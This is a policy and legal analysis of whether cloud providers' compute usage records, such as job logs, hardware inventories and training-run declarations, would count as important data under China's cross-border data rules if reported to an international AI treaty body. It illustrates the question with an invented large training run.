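# Whether compute usage records count as important data under China's cross-border data rules

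## What compute usage records contain and which Chinese rules apply

Compute usage records show who used computing hardware, how much of it they used and for what. Cloud providers, data-centre operators and AI developers keep them mainly to bill customers, plan capacity and trace faults. The records have also become politically useful, because training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and the records of those chips are among the few traces an outsider could check. Several researchers have therefore based proposals for international AI agreements on them.

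In China, such reporting would be subject to laws that restrict the export of data. A company needs state approval before it sends abroad "important data", which the law defines as data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. Stricter rules cover core data and state secrets. Whether a given record needs approval depends on what kind of data it is, whether an authority has declared such data important, and who would receive it. A record can be sensitive even if no authority has listed it, and sending a routine record to a foreign government can still cause legal trouble.

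### What the proposals ask for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, all designed by researchers. It finds compute usage reporting in five, a registry of chip locations in seven, and identity checks on compute providers' customers in two. The proposals differ considerably in how much a provider would have to hand over.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed text, a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Governments would report every training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, a measure of the run's total computation) to a new international technical body before the run starts. The report would include the training code, the training data and an estimate of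 total FLOP, though inspectors could only review the code and data on site, not take them away. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Governments would also submit a register of their chip clusters and update it every 90 days. The technical body would share what it learns about declared runs with the US and Chinese governments.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) places more of the burden on cloud providers. Above a set threshold, a provider would verify each customer's identity, document the intended project, log all access and usage under the user's name, and open the logs to regulators. Koopmanschap and Barten count this proposal under customer checks rather than usage reporting, so their figure of five probably understates how many designs depend on usage data.

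Compute usage records may also need to show that a forbidden run did not happen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets others check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The registry has to cover everything that ran on the chips, including small customers' jobs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also distinguish checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones, and focus largely on doing both without exposing confidential data.

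### Six kinds of record

Compute providers already collect much of this information. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) draws on conversations with providers and published privacy policies to establish what they hold. Providers routinely collect customer details, billing data and cluster-wide measurements, and some also collect measurements from individual machines. They normally can't see customers' code or training data. The privacy policies came from American and European firms, so a Chinese provider's records may differ in detail, although the paper also cites published research from Alibaba that uses comparable cluster data.

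The customer identity file contains the documents a provider uses to identify its customer, the customer's owners and its contact persons. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such files for the United States, modelled on banking rules. For the company, they list proof of incorporation, registered office, directors, board members and tax number. For key personnel and owners, they list full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. The file also contains a short statement of what the customer wants the computing power for. No other type of record holds as much personal information. Its sensitivity otherwise depends on the customer. A file on an online retailer reveals little, but one on a defence institute shows which provider the institute uses and perhaps for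 what purpose.

The contract and billing record show what hardware the customer ordered, for how many hours and at what price. Egan and Heim point out that providers bill chips by the hour and can therefore work out a customer's total FLOP without looking at its data. The hours give only an upper limit on that total, since a rented chip may idle or run below full speed. Heim and colleagues consider these records very hard for a customer to falsify.

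A hardware inventory lists chips by model, quantity, serial number and location, along with the network links between them. It need not mention customers. It is sensitive because anyone holding the inventories of all large sites would know where a country's AI capacity is and how large it is. Governments have guarded comparable lists before. Scher and colleagues cite the START I treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms through a classified side agreement.

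The job log automatically records the chips used, start and end times, utilisation, power use and network traffic for one computing task. An analyst can use it to help identify large training runs, which hold thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, with regular traffic between machines and little traffic to the outside. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. But they caution that the researchers who tested these classifiers mostly ran the workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than a commercial cloud offers, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when each false alarm goes to a regulator. A customer can disguise a job, though this usually reduces performance. Some of the metadata in the log could also expose details of the customer's own data.

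Unlike the other records, a training-run declaration is written for an outside reader. It lists the developer, site, hardware, duration and total computation of one run. These facts are otherwise kept in separate files, and together they link a named company to a place and a level of capability. Scher and colleagues would also attach code and training data, which are not records of compute use and raise questions about trade secrets and technology control that a duration and a FLOP total may not.

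Regional or national totals add up usage over many customers, such as accelerator-hours per province and quarter. Heim and colleagues see aggregated, anonymised statistics as a way for governments to follow trends without intruding on companies. Provincial totals are less anonymous where a province has a single large cluster. A national total identifies nobody but still measures national capability, which may concern a security official more than any one customer's bill.

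### An invented case

The following case is invented, and the later discussion of each legal test uses the same figures. A developer in mainland China trains a model on 10,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips) that it rents from a Chinese cloud provider for 60 days. Each accelerator can perform 4×10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and the run achieves 40% of that speed on average. Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, so the total computation is:

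10,000 × 4×10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.3×10²⁴ FLOP

That is about twice the roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the invented run exceeds all but the highest. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the run would pass the reporting threshold in under two hours and the prohibition threshold after about a week. The case assumes a milder agreement that permits the run but requires a report on it.

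The bill shows 14.4 million accelerator-hours. At full speed, the accelerators would have performed about 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP in that time, two and a half times the amount the run actually used. An inspector would therefore need the utilisation figure in the job log, as well as the bill, to tell whether the run had crossed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

The cluster has eight accelerators per server and four servers per rack, so it fills 1,250 servers and about 313 racks. Chinese regulators usually measure data-centre capacity in racks. The register that Scher and colleagues propose would cover any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Judged by speed alone, five of this cluster's servers would be enough to exceed that threshold.

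The provider has 30,000 business customers, with 60,000 named contacts in total. Forty of these customers, with 120 contacts in total, exceed the agreement's reporting threshold. To keep the count simple, this example assumes that the contacts are the only individuals in the files. Real files would also include owners and directors.

| Record | Contents in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Customer identity file | 30,000 companies and 60,000 contacts in all; 40 companies and 120 contacts above the threshold |
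| Contract and billing record | 14.4 million accelerator-hours charged to the developer |
| Hardware inventory | 10,000 accelerators, 1,250 servers, about 313 racks, with location and serial numbers |
| Job log | Start and end times, 40% average utilisation, power draw, network traffic |
| Training-run declaration | Developer, site, 10,000 accelerators, 60 days, 8.3×10²⁴ FLOP |
| Regional or national total | The run's accelerator-hours, merged with those of other users |

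The legal problem therefore depends on how the agreement is designed. A scheme limited to large customers exports the details of 120 people, while a full registry of chip activity that kept customers' names could export the details of 60,000.

### The laws and the regulators

Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* describes three laws as the core of Chinese data governance. A State Council regulation adds detail to these laws.

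The Cybersecurity Law, adopted in 2016, governs networks and the organisations that run them. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the amendment raised the maximum fine for failures of cybersecurity protection to 10 million yuan for operators of critical information infrastructure (networks and systems the state has designated as vital) and 2 million yuan for other network operators. It also extended the law to any conduct abroad that harms China's cybersecurity. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists public telecommunications and information services among the sectors covered, so the state could designate a large cloud provider's systems as critical. Article 39 would then require the provider to store personal information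 and important data in China and pass a security assessment before providing them abroad, according to Eduverse's *网络安全法(2025修正)*, which copies the Chinese text from the regulator's website.

Two other articles are relevant to compute records. Article 23 requires network operators to record the operating status of their networks and keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Operators in China may therefore already have to keep some of the records a treaty inspector would want, although the article concerns network security and does not mention chip utilisation. The new Article 20 commits the state to supporting the construction of computing power for AI, but it does not place compute records in any protected category.

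The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, applies to all kinds of data and ranks them by importance. Article 27 of the National People's Congress' English text, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), requires organisations that process important data to designate the people responsible for its security. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, governs how organisations collect, use and transfer information about natural persons. Jernite, Chen and colleagues note in *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey, that this law's export requirements depend partly on how many people the data concern, which is why the invented case includes a head count.

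The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024) implement all three laws and took effect on 1 January 2025. Under Article 5, the state grades network data by their importance to economic and social development and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or illegally obtained them. A compute record's grade therefore depends little on what type of document it is. For example, leaking an inventory of a national computing hub could do far more harm than leaking an inventory of a small university cluster.

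Several authorities administer China's data rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates data regulation and runs the outbound security assessment, the state review that important data must pass before export. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecom, cloud and data-centre operators, so it is the natural body to decide which of a provider's records are important data. Cory (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, describes three other bodies. The Ministry of Public Security handles law-enforcement access to data, the National Data Bureau promotes the economic use of data, and the standards committee TC260 writes technical standards, including the March 2024 data classification standard that sector regulators refer to. Cory is a critic of Chinese data policy and stresses how much discretion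 these overlapping mandates leave to officials. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law confirms at least the overlap, since it gives the cyberspace authorities overall coordination and makes telecom regulators, the police and other agencies each responsible within their own remit.

### From general data to state secrets

China's rules rank data as general, important or core, in ascending order. General data is everything that is neither important nor core, and it includes most business records. Core data bears on national security, the lifelines of the economy, key matters of livelihood or major public interests. Legislators added this category only in the final version of the Data Security Law, according to Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021). State secrets come under a separate statute, the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which has its own authorities and criminal penalties.

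Personal information is a separate classification that can apply to data at any level. A customer identity file may therefore be both general data and personal information, and its exporter has to satisfy the rules for both.

### What counts as an outbound transfer

The export rules apply when a data handler, the organisation that decides why and how to process data, makes an outbound transfer. In the invented case, the provider is the handler of its identity files, bills, inventory and job logs, and the developer of its own training-run declaration.

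The March 2024 edition of the CAC's guidance for applicants describes two main kinds of outbound transfer. In the first, the handler sends abroad data that it collected or produced in its operations in China. In the second, the data stay on a server in China, but an organisation or person abroad can query, retrieve, download or export them. Remote access from abroad is therefore a transfer even if nobody there saves a copy.

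CSET's translators explain that the Chinese term for "outside" the country includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign states, so a provider that sends job logs from the mainland to its Hong Kong office has exported them. Transfers within the same company also count as exports. Cory reports that in September 2025 Chinese authorities penalised the fashion house Dior for transferring personal information to its French parent without approval.

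The hypothetical provider makes no outbound transfer by filing its report with MIIT in Beijing. But if it gives staff of an international body in Geneva a password to an online dashboard, it transfers abroad every record they can open there, even if they never open any.

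## How Chinese law defines important data

The Cybersecurity Law of 2016 introduced the term "important data" into Chinese law and restricted the export of such data, but did not define the term. The Data Security Law of 2021 did not define it either. Its Article 21 created the national system for grading data and required regulators and local governments to draw up catalogues of important data for their own sectors and regions. Legislators probably left the term undefined on purpose, according to China Brief's *China's "Important Data" Regime Challenges Global Norms*, a 2023 article from the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank.

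Hong Yanqing, a law professor and one of the main drafters of China's data standards, explained the category of important data in 2021. He argued, as quoted in China Brief, that data held by a company are often worth more to the country than to the company, so a leak can do more harm outside the company than inside it. His example was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which the misuse of corporate data in two political campaigns hurt the affected societies far more than it hurt the company. He concluded that the state must decide "from the top down" which data matter. By this logic, a cloud provider's billing records could legally count as important data even if the provider considers them routine.

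### The definition in Article 62

The CAC's 2022 measures on outbound security assessments gave a general definition of important data. It covered any data that may endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety if someone tampers with, destroys, leaks, or illegally obtains or uses it. This definition is so broad that almost any sensitive business record could meet it.

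Article 62 of the 2024 Network Data Security Management Regulations narrows the 2022 definition of important data but keeps the same protected interests. The data must now belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale. They must also be data whose loss or misuse "may directly jeopardize" the protected interests. The 2022 wording did not include "directly". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing's Latest Data Security Regulations Create Framework* gives the Chinese text of the article with an English translation.

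Article 62 does not name the specific fields, groups or regions, so those limits are loose. The limit on precision and scale is slightly stricter. The Chinese text joins the two with "and" (精度和规模), although Jamestown's English translation has "or", so data that qualify on this basis alone must be both detailed and extensive. That would exclude one customer's bill, which covers too little, and a national total, which is too coarse. A regulator could probably avoid this requirement by treating cloud computing as a specific field.

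A job log's grade depends on what would follow if the log leaked. This is true even if the log will only be given to a treaty inspector with permission, which is neither a leak nor an illegal use. The recipient's trustworthiness therefore makes no difference when the log is graded.

In the phrase "may directly endanger", "may" broadens the definition because harm need only be possible, but "directly" limits it to harm that follows closely from a leak. Article 62 does not specify how closely. Jamestown Foundation considers the definition an improvement on the earlier laws but still vague.

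### The national standard and its Appendix G

The most detailed general test is in national standard GB/T 43697-2024, SAMR's *Data security technology — Rules for data classification and grading* (2024). SAMR, China's market regulator, issued it in March 2024, and it took effect that October. The "T" in its number marks it as a recommended standard, so it is not legally binding on companies, but it has influence because regulators use it to write their catalogues. Two of its drafters, Shan Boshen and Zuo Xiaodong (2024), call it a foundation for managing outbound transfers. SAMR's foreword lists Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu and China Telecom, which have large cloud businesses, among the drafting organisations.

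The standard excludes state secrets and military data. Its definition of important data ("key data" in the English edition) covers "data in specific fields, groups, regions, or reaching a certain accuracy and scale". Data affecting only the organisation itself or individual citizens are "generally not regarded as key data", according to a note in the standard.

To grade data, a company first identifies the item to be graded, which may be a single database field, a whole dataset or a statistic. It then considers eight factors: domain, group, region, precision, scale, depth, coverage and importance (Huld, *China Releases Technical Standards Guiding the Classification of "Important" Data*). Depth means how much hidden or detailed information someone could extract by processing the data. Finally, the company estimates whom a leak would hurt and how badly. The following table condenses the standard's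 grading matrix from a Japanese translation by CISTEC (2024), Japan's centre for information on security trade control.

| Who or what a leak would harm | Especially serious harm | Serious harm | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | Core data | Core data | Important data |
| The economy, social order or the public interest | Core data | Important data | General data |
| Only organisations or individuals | General data | General data | General data |

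General harm, the lowest degree, is enough where national security is concerned, whereas harm to the economy must be serious, so the result depends heavily on which type of harm an official chooses. The CAC's draft guidelines for financial information services (2026) define general harm to national security broadly, as a threat to political, military, economic, technological or resource security. The draft applies only to financial information, but a telecom official who borrowed its wording could describe many leaks about AI as a threat to technological security.

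The exception for data that affect only the organisation is limited too, because a note to the matrix says that large-scale harm to organisations or individuals may also harm national security, the economy or the public. A leak about 30,000 cloud customers may therefore fall outside the exception, even though a leak about one customer clearly falls under it.

Appendix G contains the criteria for identifying important data. The standards committee TC260 began drafting them in 2021 as a separate standard and circulated several drafts, but never issued it, according to CISTEC. Linklaters (2024), an international law firm, compared the appendix with a version of the criteria that leaked in 2023 and found that the committee had dropped undisclosed government, intelligence and law-enforcement data, and added data that may affect the security of AI. Linklaters guessed that the dropped items had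 moved to the higher categories of core data or state secrets.

CISTEC's translation lists 18 criteria, and data that meet any one of them can qualify as important. The grading rules still apply, so harm must be shown even when data meet a criterion. Seven of the criteria could plausibly cover compute usage records. *数据分类分级实践指南 2.0* (2024), a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch, reproduces all seven in Chinese.

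| Subject | Data the criterion covers | Examples in Appendix G |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Data on China's technological strength, international competitiveness or export-controlled items | Major research results, source code, chip layouts, important parameters |
| Critical information infrastructure | Data on its operation, protection, core hardware and supply chain that could help a cyberattack | System configuration, network topology, maintenance data, audit logs |
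| Help for attackers | Data that could support cyberattacks on key targets | Lists of sensitive customers such as government and defence-industry bodies; undisclosed purchases |
| Protected sites | Data on the physical security of key sites, or undisclosed locations | Building plans, internal layout and security of important companies and assets |
| Foreign restrictions | Data that others could use to impose discriminatory bans or limits on China | Production and trade of special goods |
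| The economy | Data on the whole economy or a key sector, or on industrial competitiveness | Unpublished statistics, trade secrets of key companies |
| Other security fields | Data that may affect security in other fields, including technology, networks and AI | None |

None of the 18 criteria mentions computing power. One covers data that, in Linklaters' translation, "relates to China's scientific and technological strength, affects China's international competitiveness". The criteria also refer to critical information infrastructure and to physical infrastructure such as railways and oil pipelines, but an ordinary commercial data centre is not automatically either of these.

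### The six records against the criteria

A customer identity record for an online retailer meets none of the criteria, while one for a defence institute resembles the example of a sensitive customer list. Under the standard, the highest level of harm determines the grade, so one such record can raise the grade of the whole file. The provider in the invented case might therefore have to treat the details of all 30,000 customers as important data because a few are sensitive. It could avoid this by keeping its government and defence customers in a separate file, graded on its own.

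A contract and billing record normally affects only the two companies that signed it. The developer's bill for 14.4 million accelerator-hours would interest its competitors, but the exception covers private losses to a competitor. The exception might not apply if the customer is a sensitive body whose purchases are undisclosed, or if the developer is a "key company" whose trade secrets affect the competitiveness of an industry. Appendix G does not define "key company", but a regulator could reasonably apply the term to one of China's leading AI developers.

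Hardware inventories fit the wording of Appendix G better than any other compute record if the state has designated the provider's systems as critical information infrastructure. The criterion for such infrastructure expressly covers core hardware assets and supply chains. Without that designation, the provider could argue that a list of 10,000 accelerators in 313 racks describes ordinary business property, especially if the site's address is public. The serial numbers weaken this argument because a foreign government could use them to trace how restricted chips reached China and then close the route, which would make the criterion on foreign restrictions relevant.

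Designation as critical infrastructure also matters for the job log, because the examples of important data for such infrastructure include audit logs and maintenance data. Records of traffic between machines could help an attacker reconstruct the network, but a job's start time and a 40% utilisation figure would not help much. A provider could send a treaty body start times and utilisation figures without the traffic records.

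The exception for data that affect only an organisation cannot cover a regional or national total, because the total doesn't identify anyone. An unpublished figure for national accelerator-hours is a statistic about a key sector, and arguably also a measure of technological strength. The Cloud Security Alliance Greater China Region (云安全联盟大中华区) recommends a lower grade for data that have become public, so publication would change the assessment. If MIIT had already published a comparable total, a company would have a good argument that repeating it abroad could do no new harm.

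### Whether a training-run declaration is important data

The argument for treating a training-run declaration as important data depends on what the declaration reveals about the country, since it contains no customer list or network map. The premises are that a declaration reveals national AI capacity, that a rival could use that knowledge, and that this use would directly harm national security.

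The claim about national capacity is most convincing for a very large run. The invented declaration shows that a named Chinese developer could keep 10,000 accelerators working at one site for 60 days, but one company's run is a poor measure of a country's capacity. The invented run is only about twice the size of the one behind DeepSeek-R1, so foreign analysts would learn little from its disclosure about the upper limit of Chinese capacity. They would learn much more from the disclosure of a run ten times larger for an unannounced model. The claim therefore holds for some declarations and not for others, which is a reason to grade them by scale instead of treating them all alike.

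A rival that knows the chips' peak speed could calculate the 40% utilisation from the declaration and see how efficiently the developer runs its hardware. A government that restricts chip exports could use such results to judge whether its restrictions work, and an intelligence service would learn which site to watch. But nobody could copy the model from the declaration, since it contains no code, design or training data. Foreign governments may also have good estimates already, in which case the declaration mainly makes them more certain.

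The premise that the harm would be direct is the easiest to dispute. After a leak, foreign officials would have to decide to act on the information, and their action would have to slow Chinese AI development enough to affect national security. By contrast, an attacker could use a leaked network map immediately. On an ordinary reading of "directly", the declaration seems to fail the test. However, the criterion on foreign restrictions weakens this objection, because it covers harm from discriminatory bans, which always depends on a foreign government's decision. An official could argue that tighter chip controls after a leak are the same kind of harm.

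The developer might also reply that a leak would hurt only its own business. That reply works for a minor company, but a leading developer again faces the criterion on key companies' trade secrets. The argument for treating declarations as important data is strong enough to support a regulator who wants to classify those for the largest runs, but rather weak for the invented run on its own. Removing the developer's name and the site from the declaration would weaken the argument further, but would also leave inspectors with little to check.

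### Adding harmless records together

A treaty would collect many records, and a full set can reveal what no single record does. If the hypothetical provider owned 2% of China's AI accelerators, its inventory would show 2% of national capacity, and the inventories of fifty such providers would show all of it, including where the accelerators are located.

Under one of the standard's general principles, as Huld describes it, companies must consider how combining data from several fields, groups or regions affects security. Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Hu Minzhe (2022), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explained that under the 2022 draft, a dataset starts at the level of its most sensitive item, and its scale may then raise that level.

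The standard also has a category of "derived data", meaning data produced by statistics, correlation, mining, aggregation or de-identification. The 2022 draft lowered the level of masked data, but raised it for statistics on the characteristics or movements of large groups and for data merged from many sources. The final standard keeps its guidance on derived data in an informative appendix, which carries less weight than Appendix G. Under this approach, removing customers' names from usage data reduces the privacy risk, but aggregating the data nationwide may increase the security risk.

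Beijing's rules on car-charging data offer a close comparison for compute usage records. 北京市人民政府's (the Beijing city government's) *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) lists data that need a review or filing before companies export them from the city's free-trade zone. Its important data included data on how a region's charging network operates, such as the location, use and billing of chargers. The 2025 edition added running times, but limited the entry to data that cover a certain share of the region. Cloud providers record much the same facts about their accelerators. If regulators treated compute in the same way, only a dominant provider's logs would be important data.

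The rules are less clear when the data is combined abroad. Each Chinese provider grades the data it holds, and the invented provider never holds the other forty-nine inventories. The standard's language on aggregation most naturally covers data that a company combines itself. On that reading, fifty providers could each export general data, and a treaty body could combine it into an important dataset. A Chinese official would probably not ignore that result, and could classify each inventory as a necessary part of the whole. If MIIT collected the inventories and sent them on together, the problem would arise inside China, because the complete set would exist there before export.

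### Broad and narrow readings of the regime

Some observers see the category mainly as a tool of state discretion. Jamestown Foundation describes the 2024 Regulations as part of a system that enforces the Communist Party's increasingly broad ideas of national security. China Brief notes that many regulators and local governments may define important data, each with substantial freedom, and that companies must report their holdings to them. Appendix G supports this view, since its last two criteria cover any other data that may affect security in a long list of fields, or that may seriously harm the economy, social order or the public interest. In a 2024 survey of Chinese export controls, CISTEC warned that including export-controlled technology could undercut the government's easing of data transfers.

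Other evidence suggests that the category has been narrowing since 2024. Linklaters reports that the State Council's 2024 action plan told authorities to define the scope of important data "scientifically" to attract foreign investment. In March 2024, the CAC eased the rules for companies whose data no authority has declared important. Article 62 then added the direct-harm requirement, and Beijing added its regional share for charging data.

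The definition of important data is narrowing, but unevenly. The 2025 edition of Beijing's list narrowed the charging entry but widened another, which now covers traffic and location data that could reveal sensitive sites when aggregated and analyzed. Identification of important data is also unfinished in many sectors. According to Linklaters, the CAC put its draft for financial information services out for comment only in January 2026. Sector regulators can still add new entries under a narrower general definition.

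The broad reading fits the legal text better, but the authorities have recently applied the narrow one. The text matters more than usual for compute records because China has never had to decide whether to send them to an international inspectorate, and its officials would probably treat such a request more cautiously than an ordinary business transfer. The standard allows them to do so because, besides the tests of harm, scale and precision, its grading rules include any data that the responsible sector regulator has assessed as important.

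## The telecom industry's test for data-centre and cloud records

MIIT is the sector regulator for cloud providers and data-centre operators. Two of its texts are directly relevant to compute usage records. One is a binding set of measures on data security, and the other is a technical guideline, YD/T 3867, which lists the kinds of telecom data that count as important. The guideline covers the operating data of large data centres, and no other published Chinese rule comes as close to settling how a provider should grade compute usage records. Neither text mentions AI training runs or reports to an international body.

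### How companies identify and file important data

MIIT issued the measures in December 2022, and they took effect on 1 January 2023. *Measures for the Administration of Data Security* (Mok, 2023) highlights their requirement that companies file catalogues of their important and core data with the regulator.

Article 3 of MIIT's measures covers industrial companies, software and IT service companies, and companies with a telecom licence. Article 10 grades their data by the harm a leak would cause. Data are important if a leak would threaten any of a dozen interests, including technology and network security, or would affect "key fields" related to national security, such as AI. They are also important if a leak would seriously harm the sector's development or have effects that spread across several companies or regions. The measures are older than Article 62 of the State Council's regulations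 and don't require the harm to be direct.

Under Article 9, general data includes any data not listed in a catalogue of important or core data. A job log that no catalogue lists is therefore general data, but an official who thinks its leak would be harmful enough could still call it important under Article 10.

The catalogues exist at three levels. MIIT draws up one for the whole sector, its local counterparts draw up regional ones, and each company compiles its own by checking its data against the relevant standards. The company files its catalogue with the local regulator, describing the source, type, grade and volume of the data, who else receives them and whether they go abroad, but does not hand over the data themselves. The regulator has 20 working days to accept the filing or explain a refusal, and the company then has 15 working days to resubmit. If the volume of any listed type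 changes by 30% or more, the company must update the filing within three months. A cloud provider that lists its job logs would probably have to update its filing often, since each new cluster produces more of them.

A draft compliance guide that 17 industry bodies compiled in 2024 gives 30 September as an example of an annual filing deadline. It advises companies to have managers, data-security heads and technical experts review the catalogue before filing it. If the regulator rejects the catalogue, the company must correct it or repeat the whole identification process.

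Holders of important data must also assess their risks at least once a year. Under MIIT's 2024 risk-assessment rules, they check whether the purpose, method and scope of their processing are lawful and necessary. In June 2024, Bird, Li and Xu noted in *Divergent approaches to the categorisation of 'important data' in China* that companies had to report on their important data without an MIIT catalogue or definition to consult. Seventeen days after the article appeared, MIIT issued a new edition of the telecom guideline, which filled much of that gap for telecom companies.

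### The draft and the issued guideline

The 2021 edition of YD/T 3867 applied only to basic telecom companies, the carriers that run the country's main networks. The 2024 edition extended it to other licence holders and replaced an appendix of examples with general rules. According to *YD/T 3867-2024 English PDF*, a listing by a seller of translated standards, MIIT issued the new edition on 5 July 2024 and it took effect on 1 October.

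The clauses and thresholds cited here come from the draft submitted for approval, written by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. *21项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表* (2025), a table of newly issued telecom standards, gives the issued edition's scope in almost the same words as the draft. Large changes of approach are therefore unlikely, but the numbers could still differ.

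The numbers may also have changed since. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on MIIT's guidelines for identifying important data* (2024) records that MIIT sought comments on a proposed amendment in October 2024, only days after the new edition took effect. A second round of consultation, on a revised text, closed on 18 November.

Like the national standard, YD/T 3867 is recommended, so it does not directly bind companies. But Article 7 of MIIT's measures requires companies to use the relevant standards when they identify important data. A provider that ignored the guideline would have to explain to its local regulator what it had used instead.

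### Which companies and facilities the guideline covers

The guideline applies to companies, including data-centre operators, that hold a telecom licence and decide for themselves why and how they process data. It also covers cloud providers, because MIIT's January 2025 guide on data-centre customers' data counts "internet resource collaboration", the Chinese licence category for cloud services, as data-centre business. The guide also lists model training and the scheduling of computing power among these companies' services. A company that rents out accelerators by the hour is therefore well within the guideline's scope.

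Most of the guideline's rules concern "important network facilities and information systems", which clause 3.4 defines. A data centre or cloud platform qualifies if it has at least 500 petabytes of storage or at least 10,000 server racks. The rack figure follows an existing convention. iResearch (2020), a Chinese market research firm, classes a data centre as "super-large" once it reaches 10,000 standard racks.

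A smaller system can qualify if its operator was worth at least 10 billion yuan at the end of the previous year or had at least 100 million active users during that year. The system must also have a network security grade of three or higher on a five-level scale based on how much damage its failure would do. Critical information infrastructure in the telecom sector qualifies at any size, and so does any other facility that the regulator designates. The remaining categories are backbone networks, satellite networks and the upper levels of the domain name system.

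Oddly, the valuation test can turn a company's operating records into important data even if nothing in them has changed. A cloud company worth 9 billion yuan could run a level-three system for years without meeting the test. If a rise in its share price then took its value past 10 billion, its records would become important data the following January.

### What counts as important data at a qualifying facility

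The guideline separates a qualifying facility's planning and construction data from its operation and maintenance data. In the first category, important data include the facility's plans, detailed building data for its machine rooms, its performance parameters, and purchases of important equipment, software and services. In the second, they include monitoring results, resource data, operating information, maintenance strategies and maintenance statistics.

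A hardware inventory fits this list easily. The number and model of the accelerators are resource data, and their speed is a performance parameter. If the inventory includes purchase dates and suppliers, it may also count as procurement data. Providers probably keep such inventories already, because in its 2025 guide MIIT expects operators that sell or rent out equipment to record its brand, model, main performance figures, purchase date and source.

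It is less clear whether a record becomes important simply because it matches an entry. Under clause 6.2, a company first describes the data using the same eight factors as the national standard, then considers whether a leak would have a major effect on the public interest or national security. Examples of such effects include an interruption of internet services and a leak of advanced technology. Under clause 6.3, however, data matching any of its entries "are" important data, with no further reference to harm.

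The wording of clause 6.3 better fits the reading that the list is decisive. A provider could object that this would make the analysis of harm pointless, but an official could reply that the drafters had already weighed the harm when they chose the entries. A cautious provider would treat the list as decisive, since leaving important data out of the catalogue is riskier than including too much.

### Entries that apply to any licence holder

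Some entries apply regardless of the facility's size. One covers unpublished statistics that a company derives from its operations, if they reflect the national economy, trends in the telecom industry or the general state of its core business. A provider's own total of accelerator-hours in a province might reflect only that provider's sales, but a total compiled from several large providers would be hard to exclude from this entry.

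The word "unpublished" matters because some national figures are already public. The China Communications Standards Association (CCSA, 2025) reported 10.85 million standard racks in use and 788 EFLOPS of AI computing power (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second). Those figures measure capacity, but a treaty body would also ask how much of that capacity developers had used, and there may be no comparable public figure for that.

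Personal information becomes important data under the guideline when it concerns at least one million people, or at least 100,000 people with "certain characteristics". The hypothetical provider's customer files name 60,000 contacts, which is below both thresholds. The guideline has no entry for lists of sensitive customers, so a provider with defence customers would still have to check its identity files against Appendix G of the national standard.

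Two other entries could affect a training-run declaration. One covers data that reflect major technological achievements in information and communications, and the other covers data from state research programmes in telecoms that are related to national security. A duration and a FLOP total describe the scale of a project more than its technology, so a declaration about an ordinary commercial run would probably fall under neither entry. At least one would probably apply if the run were part of a national security programme.

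Finally, the guideline covers data that someone could use to attack particular sites, equipment or people, if the attack would endanger national security and human life. An inventory that marks each rack on a floor plan could help an attacker, but one that gives only a city and a number of accelerators would be of little use.

### The invented cluster in three settings

Suppose first that the 10,000 accelerators stand in a 12,000-rack campus owned by a large listed cloud company. The campus passes the rack threshold, so it is an important facility regardless of the company's value, and the inventory of the cluster is very likely important data. The provider could object that the cluster fills only 313 of the 12,000 racks, or 2.6%, and that the guideline's introduction to this group of data refers to the facility's "overall" development. But resource data is a separate entry with no minimum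 quantity, and an inventory of the campus's most advanced hardware is hardly trivial.

If the same cluster were at a 400-rack site run by a small licensed operator, the site would have too few racks to qualify. If accelerators cost 150,000 yuan each, the cluster costs 1.5 billion yuan, so a company could own it and still be worth far less than 10 billion yuan. Unless the regulator designated the site or the state had made it critical information infrastructure, neither the inventory nor the job log would match the entries for important facilities. The accelerators, training run and developer are the same as at the campus, so a foreign intelligence service would learn just as much about Chinese AI from a leak.

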